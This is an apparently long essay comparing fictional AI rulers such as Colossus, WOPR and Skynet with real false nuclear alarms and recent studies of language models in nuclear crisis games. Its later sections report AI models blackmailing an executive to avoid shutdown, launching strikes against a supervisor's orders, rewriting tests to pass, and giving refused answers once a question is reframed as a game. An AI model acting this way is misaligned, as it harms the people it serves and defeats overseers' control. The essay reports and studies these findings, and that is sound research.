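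Colossus and Landru are otherwise rather alike. The Dissolve's *Part Eight* describes Colossus as unable to tell the spirit of its mission from the letter, and Kirk says almost the same of Landru. A machine with that fault should be hard to persuade with a speech about what its founder really wanted. Even if Kirk did convince Landru, it could have opened the doors and let people run their own town instead of blowing up. But *Star Trek* was a weekly television series, so the episode had to get rid of the machine and free the *Enterprise* to leave by the end of the hour.

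Secret sabotage is least likely to work against Colossus because of the machine's design. Technicians have to touch the weapons it controls, and it can punish any mistake at once. The film is less convincing about how Colossus catches the technicians, since the false detonators are supposed to be undetectable. Yet in the first sequel, after Colossus has had five more years to entrench itself, a secret plot brings it down. The plot works because the Martians know something that Forbin didn't, and because Jones needed Colossus gone before they could invade.

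Real surveillance has been easier to fool. *We Defend Every Place* opens with Operation Igloo White, which the United States Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 at a cost of nearly a billion dollars a year. The operation used aircraft and computers to try to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos to the communist forces in South Vietnam. Thousands of sensors disguised as twigs, plants and animal droppings detected engine noise and the smell of urine. Computers in Thailand calculated where the traffic was going and guided jets there, and they could even release the bombs while the pilot only watched.

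The guerrillas played tape recordings of trucks and left out bags of urine, and the Americans bombed empty jungle. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee reported that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had some advantages over Forbin. Their enemy wanted to believe the count, they could choose where to set up their decoys, and they didn't have to work inside the system they were deceiving.

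## Would a machine in charge of weapons keep the peace?

In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Jason Dill argues that machines have no self-interest to bias them, and most stories about peace-enforcing machines rely on some form of this argument. People go to war because they are frightened, angry or proud, so a ruler without these emotions ought to be safer with the weapons. But such a machine still has some aim, which may not be peace. In five works from 1967 to 1984, military or ruling computers aren't trying to keep the peace.

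### Computers with other aims

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which the American magazine *If* printed in March 1967, the machine in charge of the weapons is hateful rather than calm. A third world war becomes too complicated for people to run, so the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an enormous underground computer called AM. AM becomes conscious, links its parts together and kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman. When the story opens, it has been torturing them for 109 years. It tells Ted, the narrator, how much it hates them. Ted thinks it hates them because its makers built it for war, giving it a mind that can think about anything but no way to use it except to hurt people.

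The rival computers in *Colossus* also join up, but to stop their countries fighting. Ellison assumes that a machine with a mind will also have feelings, and that one built to kill will have terrible ones. Nobody in the story designs the machine's hatred, and the man who explains it may be insane. But if a machine can develop feelings that nobody designed, its makers can't guarantee that it will rule without anger.

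In *Phoenix: Future*, a comic by the Japanese artist Osamu Tezuka that ran in 1967 and 1968, the computers that rule two cities start a war. In the year 3404 the Earth's surface is almost lifeless, and people live in five underground cities, each ruled by a computer whose decisions nobody questions. Masato, a young official in the city of Yamato, runs away with Tamami, a shape-changing alien whom the law requires him to destroy. The computers of Yamato and its rival, Lengood, disagree about the fugitives. Each has calculated that it is right, so they go to war. Nuclear explosions destroy all five cities, including three that had no part in the dispute.

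Tezuka's two computers, which each govern one city, can come into conflict without anger. Each treats its own answer as certain, and no higher authority can settle the disagreement. Hobbes thought roughly this situation made people fight. Asimov's four Machines avoid the problem because they all work for humanity as a whole.

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981, begins with a mock-historical preface about the Pentagon's attempts to build a perfect strategist. Each computer is more intelligent than the last, and the most intelligent ones are useless to the army. GOLEM XIV tells the generals that it has no interest in their doctrine or in America's place in the world. Another machine in the programme advises them that universal disarmament is the best guarantee of peace. GOLEM XIV ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists about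 evolution and the limits of the human mind, and eventually it stops talking to people.

Lem assumes that a mind can outgrow the purpose its makers gave it. GOLEM XIV's loss of interest in war does little for peace, because it doesn't stop anyone else from fighting. The generals could presumably go back to an earlier model that was intelligent enough to plan a war but would not get bored with it.

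In *WarGames* (1983), American missile officers receive what looks like a real order to launch in a surprise test, and 22 per cent of the crews fail to carry it out. The Air Force replaces them with a computer, WOPR, which constantly simulates wars. David Lightman, a Seattle teenager looking for unreleased video games, gets into WOPR by telephone and picks "Global Thermonuclear War". WOPR puts the game's Soviet attack on the screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. It answers "What's the difference?" when David asks whether this is a game or real.

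The general in charge nearly retaliates, but WOPR's designer persuades him to wait, and people at the bases that the screens show as destroyed answer the telephone. WOPR then tries to find the launch codes so that it can finish the game itself. David has it play noughts and crosses against itself until it discovers that good play always ends in a draw. It runs through its war plans, finds no winner in any of them, and concludes, "The only winning move is not to play."

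The ending is hopeful, but WOPR's aim throughout is to win, and it stops because its simulations show that it can't. If one of them had shown an American victory, even a mistaken one, WOPR would have had every reason to resume its search for the launch codes.

Skynet, the computer in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), hardly appears in the film. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains in a few sentences that its makers trusted it to run the whole American defence network, and that it became intelligent and saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". It took a microsecond to decide to exterminate them. The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), adds that Skynet's operators had tried to shut it down, and that it fired at Russia because it knew the Russian counter-attack would kill its enemies in America.

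Skynet's aim seems to be survival. In the first film, it could also be doing its original job of removing threats to the network, but with a much broader idea of who counts as a threat, just as the watchbirds broaden the definition of murder. Deterrence works only on an attacker who cares about what retaliation will hit. Skynet doesn't care, so it can use retaliation, the threat that had restrained human governments for decades, as a weapon.

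### When the screens were wrong

No government is known to have let a computer decide on its own to start a nuclear war, but warning computers have falsely indicated that one had begun. This happened at least three times within four years.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the radar stations and satellites, none of which had detected anything. In a close parallel to the plot of *WarGames*, a simulated attack from a test had got into the live system.

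On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more, then none. The Pentagon's displays gave different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors, which showed nothing. The false alarm recurred three days later. Investigators blamed a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. The system constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had been changing some of the zeros to twos.

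The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four months after *WarGames* opened, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. In Orlando's account Petrov did nothing, but Petrov himself said he telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He later called this a fifty-fifty guess. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

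Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed on the warning. That may be too strong, since they could have waited for their ground radars to confirm it. RTVI also retells his account of an alarm in October 1960, when a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway.

The computers could not panic, but they had bad information, and a machine that controlled the missiles and acted on that information would have started a war. This doesn't prove that people are always safer. In 1979 and 1980, pilots and bomber crews acted on the false warnings for several minutes. The Americans avoided disaster largely because officers could check the sensors directly, which a computer could also do. Even Petrov's rule about five missiles would be easy to program, but someone would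 have to think of it beforehand, and Petrov thought of it only during the alarm.

### Language models as national leaders

A *language model* is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and companies often train it further to follow instructions. Researchers can ask one to play the leader of a country in a crisis and see what it does. The models control no real weapons, so these experiments test the choices a machine might make or recommend.

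Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study now mainly of historical interest, tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for fourteen turns, choosing actions that ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at first. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

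The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. One of its explanations for a nuclear attack was "I just want to have peace in the world." Colossus could have given the same reason, but a model like this one mostly continues a text with likely words, so the explanation isn't good evidence that the model had an aim.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2025 study of twelve newer models that found similar results. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

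In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as two opposing nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Twelve of the games had a deadline. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made the action more extreme than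 the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. This table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
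| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both through accidents) |

GPT-5.2 changed most between games with a deadline and games without one. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. In one game, it spent eighteen turns building a reputation for restraint, then chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. A real nuclear crisis would also have a deadline, because a missile can arrive in less than half an hour.

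Payne gave the models eight ways to make a concession, from a token gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. At most they became less violent. Nuclear moves also did little to intimidate opponents, who backed down after only 25% of 268 such moves.

Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. The first is that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a model that has never been afraid may lack that restraint. This directly contradicts Dill's argument. The second is that people are less restrained than they look. Nuclear weapons have existed for only eighty years, and the fact that no one has used them in a great-power crisis may be partly luck.

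### One model, two very different results

A newer, larger experiment found almost no nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions. They asked each model every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

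Half the scenarios were crises with five possible responses: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests such threats this often could make them seem normal.

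GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the crisis questions. Part of the difference is that a game gives a model many chances. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, and a 2% chance on each of 16 turns adds up to:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28, or 28%

This treats the turns as independent, which they weren't, but 28% is still less than half of 64%. The rules probably explain much of the remaining difference. In Payne's game, a side that refused to match its opponent lost territory and then the game, whereas Jensen and colleagues' questions had no winner. Nuclear war in Payne's game destroyed armies and arsenals, but the score didn't count civilian deaths separately.

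The roles may also have encouraged aggression. In his instructions, Payne described one leader as unpredictable, cunning and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios he told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. A model that followed these instructions well would have looked reckless. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style on both. This answers the objection that one role produced all the aggression, but the game as a whole may still have encouraged it.

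Another objection is that models may act differently in a game than they would in a real crisis. In *WarGames*, when David Lightman asks WOPR whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is. Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), had nine models play a contest over an imaginary resource called "oranium", in which only one side had nuclear weapons and nobody could retaliate. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. This could mean that the games are weak evidence of the advice models would give in reality, or that anyone can get a different answer by changing the description.

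Other small changes also affect what models recommend. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent's main finding was that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In Jensen and colleagues' own experiment, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. But when a model answered the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

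That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes a machine would be steadier than a frightened president, or who wants to describe a model as hawkish or peaceful after a few games. Payne says that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with confidence, and companies have since released newer models.

Neither experiment had human players. Researchers would have to give people the same game to find out whether they would be safer, and people also make alarming choices in games. Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024, using a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than the national-security experts. So the evidence doesn't support the claim that a machine would be safer because it lacks fear, and it doesn't yet show how a real system with its own instructions and a human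 commander would behave.

### Who decides on a launch

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two governments had said this together. The statement wasn't a treaty and included no way to check whether either side complied. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials who worked on arms control treat it as only a starting point.

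In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised always to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control* describes an American official asking China and Russia to make the same promise. The Trump administration repeated the American position in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

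Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now said in some form that people will stay in control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, as cited by Jensen and colleagues.

In the United States, the promise of human control means only control by one person. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) explains that the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The policy leaves the president with the same burden that Jones's President was so pleased to hand to Colossus.

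It also leaves open how much a machine may do before the president decides. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles, and that the United States is modernising the whole command network. AI could help by checking information and presenting it more clearly. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present systems could also overwhelm leaders with information and speed up a crisis. The officers of 1979 could consult radar stations separately. If a single AI system combined all the sensor data into one confident summary, a president might still make the final decision but have no separate source to check the summary against.

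Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means and have no way to hold each other to it. He proposes a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and technical talks on "firebreaks" that would automatically block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. He also wants governments to give up plans for immediate retaliation, so that leaders have more time to recognise a false warning. *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026), in the association's magazine, still calls for safeguards that would make the principle work in practice.

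Some governments may not want to keep the promise. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, so unlike Colossus, it still depended on a person. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that more complete automation could make nuclear threats more effective, including threats meant to force another country to give way.

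Researchers gave more than a hundred British members of parliament and over a thousand members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that Russian leaders would decide on the strike, and others that an automated system would launch it. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, members of the public who read about the automated threat were about 13% more likely to think Russia would carry it out, and members of parliament who read about it were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants didn't change their position.

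Colossus's makers wanted this kind of threat to prevent an attack, but in this experiment it slightly helped an attacker keep what it had taken. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that a country could falsely claim to have such a system, and its enemies would have no safe way to find out.

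## What have AI researchers, the public and AI models taken from these stories?

AI researchers have borrowed names from these stories more often than arguments. In his 1993 history of AI, Daniel Crevier, an engineering professor at the University of Quebec and an AI entrepreneur, called one possible future, in which computers take control from people, the "Colossus scenario". Publishers Weekly's *AI*, a review of the book, mentions his forecast that computers would be able to reason with common sense by about 2020. That was a good guess, since language models began to do well on common-sense tests over the next few years.

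The name is handy, but people who use it may have different worries. One person may be thinking of a computer that turns out cleverer than its makers expected, and another of a government that hands over its missiles and keeps no off switch. Testing the computer might help with the first problem but would do little about the second. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, Pynadath's joking guide for builders of evil AI, is about the second. Its main lesson from Colossus is to give the machine good effectors, the parts it uses to act on the world.

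### Sorting the machines by their goal

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, group Colossus with V.I.K.I. and Williamson's humanoids because all of them take away people's freedom in order to end conflict. Most of the paper's other examples are real, ranging from industrial robots that killed workers to a Welsh sign that displayed a translator's out-of-office message. Scott and Yampolskiy give each failure a set of codes, which they hope will make it easier to choose a response.

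| Question | Their answer for *Colossus* | How well it fits the story |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does it do? | Mental and emotional harm to individuals, social and cultural harm to communities | Incomplete, because Colossus also kills thousands |
| Did people intend it? | Partly negligence, partly intention without malice | Well, since the President means to hand over the missiles but not the government |
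| Could people have prevented it? | Only with great difficulty | Poorly, since it was easy before activation and nearly impossible afterwards |
| When did the fault arise? | In the original concept and in operation | Well, since the idea was a weapon that nobody could recall |

They do code the *Terminator* films for physical harm, so leaving it out for *Colossus* may be an oversight. They admit that their ratings of intention and preventability are partly subjective. They rate automated censorship in China as trivially preventable, presumably because a government can simply decide against it, but the President could have decided against Colossus just as easily.

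The censorship example also bears on whether Colossus fails. Scott and Yampolskiy define a failure as a system not performing its expected function. But they count the censorship as a failure even though it does what its makers intend, because many Western observers would consider the results harmful. Colossus prevents war, as its makers asked, but can be counted as a failure for the same reason.

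Sorting the machines by goal works well for Colossus and V.I.K.I., but less well for the humanoids. Their maker wanted to prevent another war, but the rule they follow doesn't mention war, so they would take over even a planet that had been at peace for a thousand years. An engineer might do better to sort the machines by whether anyone can stop them. Colossus and the humanoids would still belong together, since their makers deliberately gave up the power to stop them, but V.I.K.I. would not, since the film's heroes destroy it.

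### Can a story be evidence?

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, objected to the way people brought films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* into discussions of AI. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argued that even people who don't believe the films start from them without good reason, then argue about how far the future will differ. A forecaster has to consider many outcomes and how likely each one is, while a storyteller picks one and makes it exciting. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. Such a film would be short and unsatisfying, but that doesn't make the event any less likely.

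Detail makes this worse. At least five things have to happen in *Colossus*. The Americans give a computer their missiles, they keep no way to switch it off, it becomes far more intelligent than they planned, it decides to rule, and every attempt to stop it fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then:

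0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

Each extra step lowers the probability of the whole story, but a reader who has followed the steps one by one will probably find the story more convincing because of them.

But the 33% applies only to Jones's route, and there may be many other ways to lose control of a machine, so showing that his plot is unlikely doesn't show that the danger is small. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) complains that critics of AI risk often attack the plots of films instead of the researchers' arguments. Some have attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to reject them.

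Eden says that serious accounts of AI risk concern machines that are indifferent to people, and that the hostile machines in films are a distraction. The machines in most of these stories are neither indifferent nor hostile. Colossus isn't hostile in the way Skynet is, and the humanoids care far too much about people's safety. Eden acknowledges that some science fiction has contributed greatly to the understanding of AI and its risks.

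The usual defence of fiction is that a story can show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. This defence works better for some parts of these stories than for others. In "Watchbird", anyone can read the definition of murder and see that it covers a slaughterhouse, so the reader doesn't have to trust Sheckley. That example would be a useful warning to an engineer even if nobody ever built a watchbird. But when Colossus goes from multiplication tables to unknown physics, the reader has to trust Jones that a computer could do this.

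### Do films change people's minds?

In a survey experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects Americans' opinions of fully autonomous weapons. These weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Young and Carpenter asked people which films they had seen, and reminded some of them of popular culture before asking for their views on the weapons.

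People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this connection. But people choose their own films, and those who already distrust machines may be drawn to these ones, so the connection doesn't prove that the films caused the opposition. The reminder is better evidence because the researchers decided who received it, but it tests only the effect of having films in mind while answering, not the effect of years of watching them. The article's title answers "Yes and No" to the question of whether science fiction affects politics, which is a fair summary.

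For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a representative sample of the British public about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and other writing. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Of the eight ideas, only an easier life and a longer life caused more excitement than concern. The idea of AI becoming more powerful than people was among the best known, though ideas about automation were better known.

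These results fit the theory that people learn about AI from fiction, but the survey can't show where any particular fear came from, because people had also read plenty of news about automation and some had seen it at work. The survey also had no question about a machine that keeps the peace, so it can't show whether the British public would have found Colossus's offer tempting.

### Colossus in the newspapers

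*Colossus* returned to the press in 2026, partly because Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. On 8 September, just after leaving, he posted that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Many people on social media brought up Skynet, while others, including Keith Roysdon, thought of the older computer, Colossus. Roysdon describes these reactions in CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026).

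In April 2026, O'Keefe, in *Weather Watch*, a column in a local Californian newspaper, compared Forbin's team with today's AI leaders, who also alternate between promising great benefits and warning of what might happen. *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023) had already made the comparison. O'Keefe was one of the few to pick out the President's behaviour, and called it a "real warning sign" that he didn't want the responsibility of leading the country.

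The boldest claims appeared on 23 September in *La IA y un libro que anticipó (casi) todo* ("AI and a book that anticipated (almost) everything"), an article in Argentina's La Nación. It credits Jones with foreseeing the problem of *alignment*, or how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Colossus wants to save humanity but takes away people's freedom in doing so, which is close to what worries many researchers. The comparison is good, but it also fits Williamson's humanoids, which appeared nineteen years earlier.

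The article also finds an "illusion of control" in the story, because Forbin thinks he understands his machine until it develops abilities he never imagined. He misjudges its intelligence, but he has few illusions about control. He warns the President before the decision that nobody will be able to undo it.

La Nación compares the Cold War arms race with the current competition between the United States and China, and between private companies. Jones's two governments also compete, but the Americans don't know that the Soviet computer exists until their own finds it. Today's companies announce their models and sell access to them, so they know a lot about what their rivals can do. That knowledge may well make them hurry more than Jones's governments did.

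Roysdon is more interested in the crowd that gathers to hear Colossus speak near the end of the film. In a brief shot, a boy wears a white T-shirt with the computer's logo, a stylised eye. Roysdon points out that somebody must be making these shirts and that people must be buying them. Whoever is selling them already seems to show the self-interested loyalty that Colossus predicts.

Some writers disliked the revival. Cliff Potts, who edits the small site WPS News, writes in *Skynet, Colossus, and the Problem With Science-Fiction Apocalypses* (2026) that a compelling screenplay isn't evidence that its events are likely, an objection close to Yudkowsky's. He also thinks these films ignore engineering. An acquaintance suggested to him that someone could defeat Colossus by pouring a glass of water into its cooling equipment. Potts concedes that this probably wouldn't work in a fortified mountain,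 but uses it to point out that the machine needs power, cooling and spare parts. His case against Skynet is stronger, because Skynet starts a nuclear war that destroys much of the industry it depends on.

Potts adds that an AI might not need its own factories if it could persuade, deceive or coerce people into maintaining it, which he finds more interesting than a computer that becomes an "electronic god". But Colossus already does this to the technicians who service its missiles, so Potts is closer to Jones than he seems to realise. He also asks why people gave a computer authority they couldn't safely revoke, a question most of the admiring articles miss.

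In *AI*, a letter to the *Arizona Daily Star*, Joubert asks how a fiction writer could have seen the problem in 1970 when programmers and scientists didn't. She saw the film at a drive-in just after finishing computer programming school. But some scientists had seen the problem, including Norbert Wiener, who answered Dubarle sixteen years before Jones's novel came out.

People who say a novel predicted the future also tend to overlook failed predictions, such as the living moons of Mars in Jones's third Colossus book. Twentieth-century writers produced a great many computer stories, and a journalist in 2026 can pick the one that fits the news.

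### What a language model remembers of science fiction

Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about science fiction, so researchers can ask them what they would do in the machines' place. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) did this on a large scale in *SciFi-Benchmark* to find out whether a robot run by a modern language model would behave like the robots in fiction.

The researchers first asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list had 824 works, including 95 scientific books. For each work, the model recalled the important decisions, described each situation from the machine's point of view, and wrote what the machine did along with better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. The researchers didn't give the model any of the books or scripts, so it worked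 from memory.

People then judged a much smaller set, 264 answers to 51 questions, marking what they would want the machine to do. The researchers also had the model turn the stories into rules for good behaviour. They combined these rules into "constitutions", lists of principles they could add to a model's instructions. They then repeated the test with instructions meant to make the model misbehave, to see how well each constitution still worked.

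| Who chose | Agreement with human judgments |
|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% |
| A language model | 79.4% |
| The model with a constitution | 95.8% |
| The model under adversarial instructions | 23.3% |
| The model with a constitution under adversarial instructions | 92.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues conclude that modern models with a constitution are well aligned with human values, unlike the machines of fiction. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the stories' score mostly reflects what makes a good plot. Writers choose moments when a machine does something alarming, since a robot that always makes sensible decisions gives them very little to write about.

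The test is also fairly easy. In the question based on *The Terminator*, Skynet has decided that its creators threaten global stability and is about to launch its missiles. One of the seven possible answers is to go ahead, and the others involve holding back, asking people for advice or looking for a peaceful solution. A model can recognise the acceptable answers without being inclined to act on them, and it gives up nothing by choosing them. Under adversarial instructions, the same model did about as badly as the fictional machines, which suggests that its good behaviour depended heavily on what it was told.

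That *Terminator* question also contains a mistake. In the film, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. The model described a Skynet that acts without malice, from logic and a duty to preserve life on the planet, which makes it much closer to V.I.K.I. Sermanet and colleagues report the error themselves and argue that it doesn't matter for their purpose, since an invented dilemma can be as hard as one from a real plot. One example can't show how often such errors occur, but it suggests that a model may reproduce the general idea of a machine that attacks people for the greater good more accurately than the details of which machine did what.

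The rules have some of the same faults as the stories. One rule that the model drew from Čapek's *R.U.R.* would forbid a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". A watchbird treats switching it off as murder, so it could kill an engineer who tried to do that without breaking the rule. The researchers noticed that science fiction produces rules biased towards conflict, and they had a model check the rules and amend any with problems. While assembling one constitution of 128 rules, the model rejected 579 others on ethical grounds. The researchers offer the constitutions for research only and don't claim that these would make a robot safe.

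### Do stories about bad AI produce bad AI?

A newer worry is that the stories could help bring about what they describe. A language model is first trained on an enormous quantity of text, which is called *pretraining*, and later trained to be a helpful assistant, which is called *post-training*. Before post-training begins, the model has already been trained on many descriptions of how AIs behave, many of them by writers whose plots needed something to go wrong. It might then model its own behaviour on those descriptions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay. *Misalignment* is behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

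There was already some evidence that models can act out descriptions they were trained on. In *Taken Out of Context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When asked to reply as Pangolin, a model could answer in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The effect depended on training the model on many different wordings of the same fact. This may be relevant to famous fictional computers such as Skynet, which people describe in thousands of slightly different ways.

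Researchers at Anthropic tried something similar with bad behaviour in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They wrote two sets of invented documents about the company's model, Claude. One set said that Claude often cheats to get a high score in training, and the other said that it rarely does. Neither set contained examples of the cheating. Models trained on the first set flattered users more and occasionally rewrote the tests meant to check their code. Further training removed the worst behaviour but left some milder effects.

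The most direct test so far is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. They then tested the models on scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices before post-training |
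|---|---|
| The ordinary mixture of text | 45% |
| The same, with extra documents about AI misbehaving | 51% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% |
| The same, with extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

Post-training made the differences smaller but didn't remove them. The good examples reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while the bad ones increased them by only six. Perhaps the ordinary mixture already contained so much gloomy material that adding a little more made little difference. If the result holds for larger models, a company worried about *Colossus* would do better to add stories about trustworthy machines than to remove the novel.

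The experiment is limited because its models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, and choosing an answer on a test isn't the same as acting over many hours with real tools. The researchers also generated the extra documents to describe AIs in particular kinds of situation, so a model would get a more concentrated lesson from them than from a novel.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as though it were in a made-up scenario from the company's research on deceptive AI. Transcripts from that research had accidentally ended up in the model's training data. AI safety researchers wrote the material that misled the model, so they, like novelists, have to consider how their writing could affect AI models.

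Anthropic has since blamed a more serious problem on writing about AI. In tests published in June 2025, models worked as an email assistant at an invented company and learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival. It reported that training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the problem.

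This explanation is plausible, but it also suits the company that trained the model. A model might instead learn blackmail from crime novels, office gossip or news reports that don't mention computers. The test also reads like a thriller, and the model may be continuing the plot as a thriller would. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each kind of text, as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale.

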